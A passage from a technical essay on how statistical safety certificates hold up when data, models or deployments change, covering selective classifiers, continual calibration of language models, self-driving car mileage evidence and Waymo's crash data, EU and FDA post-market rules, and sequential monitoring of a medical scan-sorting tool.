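The new conditions often include groups that were missing from the test. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how often certificates fail in that situation. It studied selective classifiers, which answer only when they are confident enough and pass the rest to a person. The certificate limits the error rate among the cases the classifier answers. Its confidence level was 90%, so up to 10% of certificates could fail even under ideal conditions.

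Zhou and Wang used one dataset of recordings from seven types of machine, some of them faulty, and another of real photographs and fakes from seven image generators. They also simulated six groups that differed in difficulty. They first split the cases at random, so that every group appeared in both the calibration and test data. Then they calibrated on some groups and tested on the others. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded its certified limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

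| Data | Certified error limit | Random split | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated groups | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Simulated groups | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Simulated groups | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| Image generators | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| Machine sounds | 40% | 0–2% | 18–26% for three of four detectors |

The bounds held on the random splits, where calibration and test data were exchangeable. The worst results came from the simulation, in which the groups differed in several ways at once. The failure rate stayed within the permitted 10% for unseen image generators. It was well above 10% for unseen machines, but those detectors were so weak that the certified methods gave almost no answers at stricter limits.

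A few hard groups caused nearly all of the failures. Zhou and Wang ran 100 trials with held-out image generators. The certificate never failed when the test data contained at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. With one of the sound detectors, the certificate failed in 63% of trials where valves were among the unseen machines and in none of the others. A developer can therefore learn little about any one deployment from an average failure rate of 6%. A company whose users mostly submit images from the three hardest generators can expect the certificate to fail.

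Zhou and Wang tried to fix this by setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. In the simulation, this cut the failures to between 0% and 7%, but at the 10% error limit the classifier answered only 2% of cases, down from 62%. The next unseen group could still be harder than any group in the calibration data.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had better results with language models that choose from a list of options, as in routing support tickets. They certified a confidence threshold using ordinary data and two datasets chosen to differ from it, then tested the threshold on other kinds of shift. The error rate exceeded its 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. At their 90% confidence level, two or three such failures would be normal without any shift. When they used the model's highest probability as its confidence score, 5 to 15 tests failed. They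 say no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data doesn't cover, so they report only observed failures.

### The design licenses

The design-license study described earlier, *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, also shows why its worst-case bound was so far above the failures it measured. A predictive model scores a pool of 100 candidate neural-network designs and picks the one it ranks highest. The license certifies that this winner's true quality will reach a stated floor in at least 80% of searches. Earning a license requires 120 real evaluations, each testing the winner from a different pool.

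The researchers then added weak designs to the pools. They tested twelve fitted models at four levels of drift:

| Distance from the licensed pools | Worst-case failure rate | Old licenses, measured | Renewed licenses, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 100% | 7–18% | 6–18% |
| 0.098 | 100% | 6–19% | 6–15% |
| 0.197 | 100% | 7–22% | 6–16% |
| 0.393 | 100% | 8–27% | 6–12% |

The worst-case figure is 20% plus 100 times the distance, capped at 100%. The distance is multiplied by 100 because each search draws 100 candidates, and any of them might come from the changed part of the distribution. At a distance of 0.033, about 97% of searches would include at least one such candidate, and in the worst case one is enough to ruin the search. In practice the model rarely ranked a weak design first, so adding more weak designs made little difference until there were very many. The same multiplication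 would apply to a certificate for an AI agent that handles 100 separate requests in one task.

Failure rates stayed within the 20% ceiling for all 48 renewed licenses, and each renewal took the same number of evaluations, 120. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the designs but judged them by accuracy on different image datasets, and all 24 renewals also held. This is good evidence for renewal, though weaker than it would be if every renewal were independent, because the 48 renewals reuse the same twelve models. If the twelve models are the independent units, as with the near-copies of test templates, twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

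The study also found that a certificate can fail without drift when the system chooses which cases to act on. The researchers used 120 random candidates to calibrate a floor that should fail 20% of the time. It failed 12–23% of the time on new random candidates, but up to 99% of the time on the winners of searches, because choosing the highest prediction favors candidates the model overrates. Floors calibrated on winners failed at most 15% of the time. Similarly, a violation rate measured on random requests may not apply to the requests an agent chooses to handle alone because it is confident.

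### When the model itself changes

So far the artifact has stayed the same, but *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies language models that developers keep training on new tasks while using old confidence thresholds. For each question, the system returns a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The set includes every answer whose score is at or below a threshold, where a lower score means the model considers the answer more likely.

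Lost coverage can come from the new model or from new data. To separate the two, Shihab and colleagues consider an intermediate case, the new model on the old data. They prove that

lost coverage ≤ M × L × D + TV(old data, new data)

where D is the distance between the old and new models' parameters, L limits how much any score can change per unit of that distance, and M is the highest density of scores near the threshold. The first term covers the change in the model and the second the change in the data. The replays of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations separated two sources of error in much the same way.

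For a large language model, L is hard to know because it has to hold for every possible input. The developer can instead measure the effect of the model change by running the new model on stored test questions.

Shihab and colleagues trained Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral models on seven sequences of classification tasks and kept the old thresholds. Coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. In the most extreme case, Llama 3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy changed by no more than three points. This can happen because a model may still rank the right answer first but give it too low a probability to pass the old threshold. A company that checks only accuracy after an update would miss the drop in coverage.

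Some of the contrast between falling coverage and stable accuracy is weaker than it looks. In one experiment with a Pythia model, coverage on a test of logical relations between sentences fell from 87% to 34% after a single round of training on a different task, while accuracy changed by two points. But accuracy started at only 30%, about chance level for three answers, so it had little room to fall. Shihab and colleagues also report that shifts in the score distribution explain 89% of the variation in lost coverage, compared with 18% for changes in accuracy. The 89% figure is high partly because coverage is itself one point on the score distribution. The Llama result is better evidence that coverage can fail before accuracy does.

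Methods that help a model remember old tasks did not solve the problem. On the hardest sequence, mixing 5% of old training examples into the new training kept Llama 3 8B's accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8. New thresholds worked much better, as these results for the same model and sequence show:

| Threshold | Coverage lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 33.1 |
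| One new threshold, from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| One new threshold, from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 200 examples | 1.8 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 1,000 examples | 1.1 |

A single threshold for all tasks guarantees coverage only for the mix of tasks as a whole, so easy tasks can hide a shortfall on hard ones, as 270 routine tests did for the customer-service agent. The separate thresholds need 200 labelled examples per task, held out from training, and correct only for the change in the model. Shihab and colleagues tested each threshold on the task it came from, so their results don't show what would happen if the questions changed too.

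A model that keeps changing can still have a guarantee if the data remain exchangeable. In *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026) score each new example with the current model before training on it. They judge a possible answer to the next question by comparing it with every earlier example, each time using the model as it was when that example arrived. The resulting set of answers contains the right one with probability at least 1 − 2α, however the model changed. This guarantee is weaker than the usual 1 − α, and it applies to sets built from the whole series of models, so it does not certify the latest model alone.

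### Worst-case bounds and measured degradation

Researchers often find that guarantees weaken gradually under drift. The design licenses are one example, and *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) gives another, for robot-control models that decline to act when the risk is too high. The permitted rate of unsafe actions was 5%. The median rate stayed between 2.7% and 4.4% under the original conditions and four mild changes to them. It was 5.4% when noise was just beyond the calibrated range, and reached 11.2% only at considerably higher noise.

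Some guarantees do collapse, although the rates above are far below the 41% or 100% that worst-case bounds allow, and a developer might reasonably think such bounds too pessimistic to use. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) took language models that classify network traffic, calibrated them on one dataset and tested them on another. Two of the models still picked the right class 77–78% of the time, but their sets of possible answers, which should have contained the right class 90% of the time, never did. Almost all of the sets were empty, so an operator would have noticed the failure without labels, whereas an agent that starts granting forbidden refunds gives no such warning.

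The worst-case bound can't be tightened without more assumptions, because some shifts reach it. If 5% of traffic moves to a new kind of request that the agent always gets wrong, and the agent never failed on the requests that were replaced, the violation rate rises by 5 points. The total variation distance would be the same if the agent handled the new requests correctly, even though the violation rate wouldn't rise.

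Measured degradation depends on which changes the researchers chose. The design study added weak candidates that the models usually rejected. Adding candidates that the models overrated might have produced much worse results at the same distance. In Zhou and Wang's image experiment, the failure rate was 0% or 100% depending on which generators they held out. A curve that shows gradual degradation can help a developer decide which conditions to test and how wide a safety margin to leave, but it can't extend a certificate, because the next change may not resemble the ones used to measure the curve.

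Reweighting is more useful than either when the developer knows which groups have grown and has tested them well. For most other changes, new tests are better. If the developer in the opening example draws 300 requests from the new traffic, an agent with a violation rate of 2.5% will pass all of them only about once in 2,000 attempts. If an agent passes all 300, the limit is again 0.994%, and the developer doesn't need to know how much the traffic has changed.

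## Self-driving cars and evidence that is slow to gather

Retesting after every change is practical when 300 tests are enough. But a self-driving car's worst failure is a death, and deaths are so rare per mile that a single round of testing can take years. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, or about one every 92 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

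Their basic calculation is the one for a test without violations, with miles in place of tests. To show with confidence C that the death rate is at most 1 − R, where R is the probability of completing a mile without a death, the cars must drive

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. For a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

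The requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. A car that is twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving that far without one, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same hundred cars 500 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that the car's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

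The formula treats every mile as an independent draw with the same probability of a death. The car, its software and the driving conditions therefore have to stay the same for all 275 million miles. The human benchmark has to stay the same too, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer.

### Pooling miles or starting again

Developers usually keep updating their cars while the miles accumulate. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death, split evenly across five software versions. If it pools the miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. If it restarts the count at each release, it has only 55 million miles for the newest version, and the limit rises to 5.4, about five times the human rate.

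The pooled limit is much lower, but it applies to the average of the five versions. If the first four versions had a death rate of zero and the fifth had 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the average would be 1.09, and the chance of seeing no deaths would still be 5%. Without an assumption that links the versions, the pooled record therefore adds nothing to the evidence from the newest version's own 55 million miles, and it gives no limit for a sixth version.

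Chambers (2025) takes the strictest view in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He argues that any change to the code, or to a single parameter of a neural network, invalidates all evidence of safety from earlier operation. His example is a 2019 outage in which one bad firewall rule at Cloudflare took down a large part of the internet. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also doubts that data from earlier versions of machine-learning software can support claims about a new version, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

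This seems too strict as a general rule, since a release that changes only the rider's screen hardly makes the driving record irrelevant. But the mileage can't show which changes are harmless, so a developer who wants to use miles from earlier releases needs some other basis for claiming that the changes since then were.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Software-reliability researchers at City, University of London, with colleagues at Heriot-Watt University, have a method for stating this outside claim explicitly. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a full distribution over possible death rates and updates it with the driving record. This gives a probability that the particular car is safe, which the binomial bound can't provide. But when there are few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on details of the starting distribution that nobody can justify.

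Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need only two statements from the developer: a confidence θ that the death rate is at or below an ambitious goal ε, and a tiny lower bound on that rate that no car can beat, because a tyre may fail even if the software is perfect. Many distributions fit these two statements, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

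For a record without deaths, this worst case is simple. It puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, the limit that the developer wants to show, because driving is slowest to expose a car that barely exceeds the limit. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. A car that is 100 times safer has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. Weighting these chances by the prior confidence, 90% and 10%, gives about 0.893 and 0.047. The first is 95% of the total, so the developer needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's mileage.

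Most of that confidence was there before the car had driven a mile. The record only moved the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. With other starting points, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

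Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems could justify a strong prior. A system that brings the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Still, 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a lot to claim before road testing. If the goal is only to halve the human death rate, the same 90% confidence means the car must drive 137 million miles instead of 69 million. No amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the goal.

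With one death on the record and the same 90% prior, showing that the cars match human drivers takes about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the binomial bound. The worst case now puts the safe cars at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death is so unlikely at that rate that it counts heavily against the car being one of the safe ones. If the floor is one death per 10¹² miles, the requirement falls to about 920 million. The floor made no difference while the record was clean, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose confidently between these two values.

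The developer might also redesign the car after a death, which could make the earlier data obsolete (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2020).

### Carrying miles to a new version

The same method can carry evidence to a new version or a new city. The developer now also states a confidence φ that the new death rate is no higher than the old one. After 69 million miles without a death in the old setting, Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more the new one needs before the developer can be 95% confident that it matches human drivers:

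| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Full pooling is correct only in the first row. A doubt of just 1% adds 19 million miles to the requirement. With 80% confidence, the developer needs more than the 69 million miles that were enough for the old version, despite having extra evidence. This is because the strong prior applies to the old version, and for the new one the developer has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse.

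Beyond a certain point, more miles with the old version raise the requirement. An extremely long clean record is evidence that the old version was nearly perfect, and the worst-case distribution pairs that possibility with a new version just over the limit. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, the method guarantees no confidence.

Engineers have to judge whether φ should be 99% or 80% after a particular update, because the method can't supply that value, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. Lorenzo Strigini, one of the City researchers, conceded in the mailing-list discussion that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence. I think that is the right way to read these results.

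### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. Those miles don't settle whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit him. Even if this were the only death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

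RAND's benchmark is also a poor comparison for these miles. It counts people killed on all roads. Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes and compares them with human-driven vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

There is enough evidence to show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the cars' rate is 0.029 per million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate. The cars were also in about 182 crashes with any reported injury, against an expected 1,023 for human drivers. The evidence is still unclear for some narrower categories. For example, the cars had 9 head-on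 crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Waymo's own researchers have published earlier versions of this analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction in the 2025 paper was for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

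The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) gives the underlying count as 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. But the study covers only 2021 to 2024, and about four fifths of Waymo's driverless miles were driven after that period.

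### Which evidence arrives in time

Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. The table lists how long a fleet driving at that pace, with no crashes of the given type, would take to show that it matches human drivers. The rate for deaths is RAND's national figure, and the other rates are Waymo's local benchmarks.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time needed |
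|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.5 days |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 26 days |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

If a software version stays in use for three months, the fleet can gather enough evidence about injuries in that time, but the evidence about deaths goes out of date before there is enough of it. The same problem affects any AI system whose worst failures are much rarer than its updates.

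A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner. In the discussion that Chambers joined, the software researcher Derek Jones objected to RAND's assumption of only 100 cars and proposed 100,000, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year. They would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But if the version being tested were five times as deadly as human drivers, about 15 people would be expected to die over those miles. Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation at all, and the miles from mass operation come too late for that decision.

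Waymo pools all its driverless miles across software and hardware releases, because splitting them would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for Waymo's stated aim of measuring how the service has affected safety so far, but the pooled record is much weaker evidence about the latest release. If a release covered 17 million miles, about a month's driving, and made serious crashes ten times as common, there would still be a 15% chance that none occurred in that month. Waymo says it judges new releases separately, with simulations and other tests, before they go on the road.

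New cities raise the same problem. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and reweights the human benchmark to match where its cars drive. It adds a city once it has enough miles there, and Waymo (2026) included Atlanta for the first time in June. Its cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles there, reported as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would also have none 15% of the time.

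Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) counts 15 cities with Waymo service, but the comparison covers five areas, none of which has much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo paused service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

Developers can gather some evidence faster. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A developer can repeat such a test for every release, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. Counting how often a test driver has to take over is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues warn that better software may make test drivers less attentive, so they may fail to take over when they should.

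Another option is to release each version in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which combines staged release with conservative Bayesian inference. A few cars drive first, and their safe operation supports a claim about a limited amount of further driving. This keeps the early risk small, but evidence accumulates more slowly. If only 5% of Waymo's fleet used a new version, the 14 million miles needed for evidence on serious injuries would take about 17 months instead of 26 days. The developer would have to expand the release on weaker evidence or hold back the next update for more than a year.

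## Monitoring medical AI after approval

Medical regulators approve an AI tool for general use and expect its manufacturer to keep checking it, whereas confidence bootstrapping holds back most of a fleet until a few cars have driven safely. How quickly the manufacturer's checks reveal a problem depends on the statistical test and on how many outcomes are verified.

Suppose 20 hospitals use a tool that sorts head scans into an urgent queue and a routine one. Sending an urgent scan to the routine queue is a violation. The tool handles 10,000 scans a day and is certified to keep violations below 1% of them. Each day, radiologists re-read 100 randomly chosen scans and give each a label, either "violation" or "no violation".

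### Duties and calendar limits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers plan updates in advance. Its final guidance on such plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is dated August 18, 2025. Once the FDA has accepted a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers to the tool's AI functions without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's caution that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

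An update under the plan still produces a new artifact, which the old certificate doesn't cover.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan (European Commission, *Article 72*, text of July 27, 2026). Makers of medical devices can build this into the monitoring they must already do under device law. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by September 2, 2027.

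The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* includes any change of intended purpose and any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial under Article 43, an exception similar to the FDA's plan. A law of July 2026 amended the article, and the Commission's website does not yet show the new wording.

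Notified bodies, which are organisations that governments designate to check products, issue certificates for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 44*, as it stood in May 2026, limits a certificate to five years for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and to four years for other high-risk systems. Extending a certificate requires a reassessment, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it early if the system no longer complies.

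Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's July law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review (2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities among the reasons for changing the Act.

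These rules set duties and calendar limits, but they don't prescribe a statistical test, a number of labels or a maximum delay for detecting a problem. Over five years, the scan tool would handle about 18 million scans. If its violation rate rose from 1% to 3% on the first day and nobody noticed during that time, there would be 365,000 extra violations.

### Comparing two periods

Only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have a plan for post-deployment surveillance, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The position paper argues that checks by clinicians are too sporadic and often measure only average performance, and it proposes hypothesis tests with stated error rates. It covers predictive models, such as those that diagnose disease, but not language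 models.

The tests compare a sample from before deployment with one from after it, in two stages. The first looks for a change in the data. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that both samples come from the same distribution. The second looks for a drop in performance. If M₀ and M₁ are the tool's performance before and after, and τ is the largest drop that clinicians would accept, the hypotheses are

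H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Another test checks whether errors are concentrated in particular groups of patients. Dolin and colleagues list standard methods for these comparisons, from the t-test, which compares two averages, to maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions of images or other complex data.

All of the listed methods assume i.i.d. data only within each period. This is much weaker than assuming that nothing changes over the years, and it allows for the difference between periods that the comparison is meant to detect. The assumption still fails if the sample contains several scans of one patient or many scans from one faulty scanner. If the violation rate jumps from 1% to 3% halfway through a month, the month's sample has an average rate of 2%, which understates the current rate.

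The main practical difficulty is getting labels, which may arrive late, cost too much or never come. As directions for research, the paper suggests several ways to use fewer: asking experts to label the most informative cases, using cheaper substitute labels, combining several unreliable sources of labels, and estimating errors from the model's own uncertainty. Each gives up something that random sampling provides. For example, if radiologists re-read mainly the scans that the tool found difficult, violations will be more common among those scans than among all scans. The manufacturer then has to weight each result to correct for how likely that scan was to be chosen.

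The order of the two stages is also risky. The proposed workflow tests for worse performance only after it finds a significant change in the data, so a fault that the first stage misses would never reach the second.

### Repeated looks

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. A manufacturer who tests accumulating data at five equally spaced times, each time at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. With ten tests, the chance is about 19%. Testing a separate sample each month raises the chance faster because the tests are independent. Five independent tests have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, and 60 tests, one for each month of a five-year certificate, have a 95% chance.

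Published detectors have this weakness too. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv) describes a fast method that tests each new window of inputs at the same significance level for as long as the system runs.

The problem is just as bad for AI products graded by other AI models. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a procedure he describes as common in industry, which compares the grader's scores with human scores over a rolling window and repeats an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised an alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

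Continuing long enough makes a false alarm certain. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove that if the chance of a misleading result at step t is at least cₜ, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one by step T is at least

1 − exp(−(c₁ + … + c_T))

If that chance is only 0.1% for each labelled scan, it adds up to at least 95% after 3,000 labels, or one month.

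### A test that allows daily checks

An anytime-valid test avoids this by keeping a running balance of evidence. The scan tool's certificate says that the violation rate is at most 1%, and suppose the manufacturer particularly wants to detect a rise to 3%. The balance starts at 1. After each labelled scan, the manufacturer multiplies it by how much more likely the result is at a rate of 3% than at 1%:

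- after a violation, by 0.03/0.01 = 3
- after any other scan, by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98

The alarm sounds when the balance reaches 20. Each violation triples the balance, so violations in the first three labels raise it from 1 to 27 and set off the alarm. After 100 clean labels, the balance has fallen to 0.13, and setting off the alarm then takes five violations in quick succession.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

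0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

The balance therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. At a lower rate the average multiplier is below 1, and the game favours the house. Now suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. Call the chance of ever getting there q. The gamblers who reach 20 contribute at least 20q to the average final amount, and in a fair or unfavourable game that average can't exceed the starting amount. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, which in general form is

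P(the balance ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The word "ever" is why the manufacturer can check after every scan, for years, and stop whenever it likes.

The argument does not assume independence. It requires the average multiplier at each step, given the earlier results, to be at most 1. This holds if the chance that the next labelled scan is a violation, given those results, is at most 1%. Unlike the binomial bound, the argument allows that chance to vary from hour to hour and depend on the past in any way, as long as it never exceeds 1%.

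This condition is stricter than a limit on the average rate. Suppose a scanner fault raises the violation rate to 10% on one day in 20, and the rate is 0.5% on the others. The long-run average is 0.975%, so a certificate for the average would be true. But ten violations among 100 labels on a faulty day would multiply the balance by more than 9,000, and the test may well raise an alarm. The alarm wouldn't refute the certificate, but most hospitals would be glad to know about such a day.

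The two multipliers come from the formula 1 + λ(x − 0.01), where x is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and λ, the size of the bet, is about 2.02. With a suitable λ, the same method works when x is any score between 0 and 1. The manufacturer may change λ as it goes, as long as it chooses each bet before seeing the result.

### How long a harmful change goes unnoticed

To find the delay, take logarithms, so that multiplying becomes adding. At a violation rate of 3%, each labelled scan adds on average

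0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

The alarm sounds when the log of the balance reaches ln 20, about 3.0. Dividing this by the average increase per label gives about 230 labelled scans. The actual average is closer to 260, because the last violation usually carries the balance past 20. At 100 labels a day, 230 labels take a little over two days. In that time the tool handles about 23,000 scans, with nearly 700 violations, and the radiologists see about seven of them. The delay varies a lot, and roughly one time in ten it exceeds 500 labels.

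The next table gives approximate delays for other violation rates, using the same bets.

| Violation rate after the change | Labelled scans before the alarm | All scans | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,520 | 152,000 | 3,000 |
| 3% | 230 | 23,000 | 700 |
| 10% | 33 | 3,300 | 330 |

The mildest of these changes does the most damage before the alarm because it takes the longest to detect. The certificate is false once the rate exceeds 1%, but at rates below about 1.8% the balance shrinks on average and the alarm may never sound. With smaller bets, the test would detect mild changes sooner. A test designed for a rate of 2% detects that rate after about 765 labels, half as many as in the table. Labelling more scans reduces the number of violations before the alarm in every case. With 10% of scans labelled, a rise to 3% would cause about 70 violations instead of 700.

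These delays apply only if the change comes just as the test starts. If the tool first runs for ten days at a rate of 0.5%, the balance falls below one millionth. Detecting a rise to 3% then takes about 1,350 labels, because the balance must first recover from that fall.

The usual remedy is to reset the balance to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but with repeated resets the test will eventually raise a false alarm. The test then no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but guarantees that the average wait before one is at least as many labels as the threshold. A threshold of 20 would be far too low, because it guarantees an average wait of only 20 labels. For an average wait of at least a year, the manufacturer needs a threshold of 36,500, and detecting a rise to 3% then takes up to about 800 labels, which is eight days and 2,400 violations. The manufacturer should also reset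 the balance after each planned update, or the old version's good record will delay the discovery of a fault in the new one.

Faults limited to one hospital are even harder to detect. Suppose the rate rises to 3% at one of the 20 hospitals, each of which handles 500 scans a day, and stays at 0.5% at the others. The overall rate is then only 0.625%, so a test on the pooled labels will probably never raise an alarm. Similarly, in Li's experiment with a fault confined to one topic, a single monitor for all topics never detected the fault, even when the better of two AI graders graded 30% of items, but separate monitors for each topic did.

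Monitoring each hospital separately requires a Bonferroni correction. With 20 hospitals the threshold is 400, and each hospital's test takes about 455 labels to detect a rise to 3%. At five labels per hospital per day, detection takes three months, during which more than 1,300 violations occur. The manufacturer can shorten the delay only by labelling more scans or accepting more false alarms.

### Alarms based on inputs

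Because labels are scarce, many monitors sound an alarm when the inputs change. A new scanner that made every image slightly brighter would change the scan tool's inputs, but the tool might sort the images just as well. A new medical guideline could make some routine findings urgent, and the tool would then break the rule without any change in the images to trigger an alarm.

In *MLDEMON*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) pointed out, in discussing earlier monitoring systems, that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy, and that detecting a change in only the correct answers requires labels. They compared three policies on eight streams of data, including emails, typing patterns and photographs of faces. The first policy collected labels on a fixed schedule. The second collected them only after a detector flagged a change in the inputs, and it usually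 did better than the first but sometimes did much worse. The third, their own MLDEMON, collected more labels when the inputs looked unusual but never stopped collecting them, and it gave the best trade-off between labels and errors. They also proved that no input detector can give the second policy a useful worst-case guarantee.

The results are several years old and mostly concern simple classifiers, but newer work is consistent with them. Li's monitor uses a cheap AI grader on every item and a more expensive one on a sample, and Li tested several rules for when to use the expensive one. Rules based on the cheap grader's scores did badly when that grader could not detect the fault. One found the fault only after spending almost 90% of what it would cost to grade every item with the expensive grader, and another never responded to the fault. A rule based on the running balance of evidence,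 which comes partly from the expensive grader, found it at 21% to 28% of the full cost. For the faintest faults, this rule was no better than using the expensive grader on a fixed share of items.

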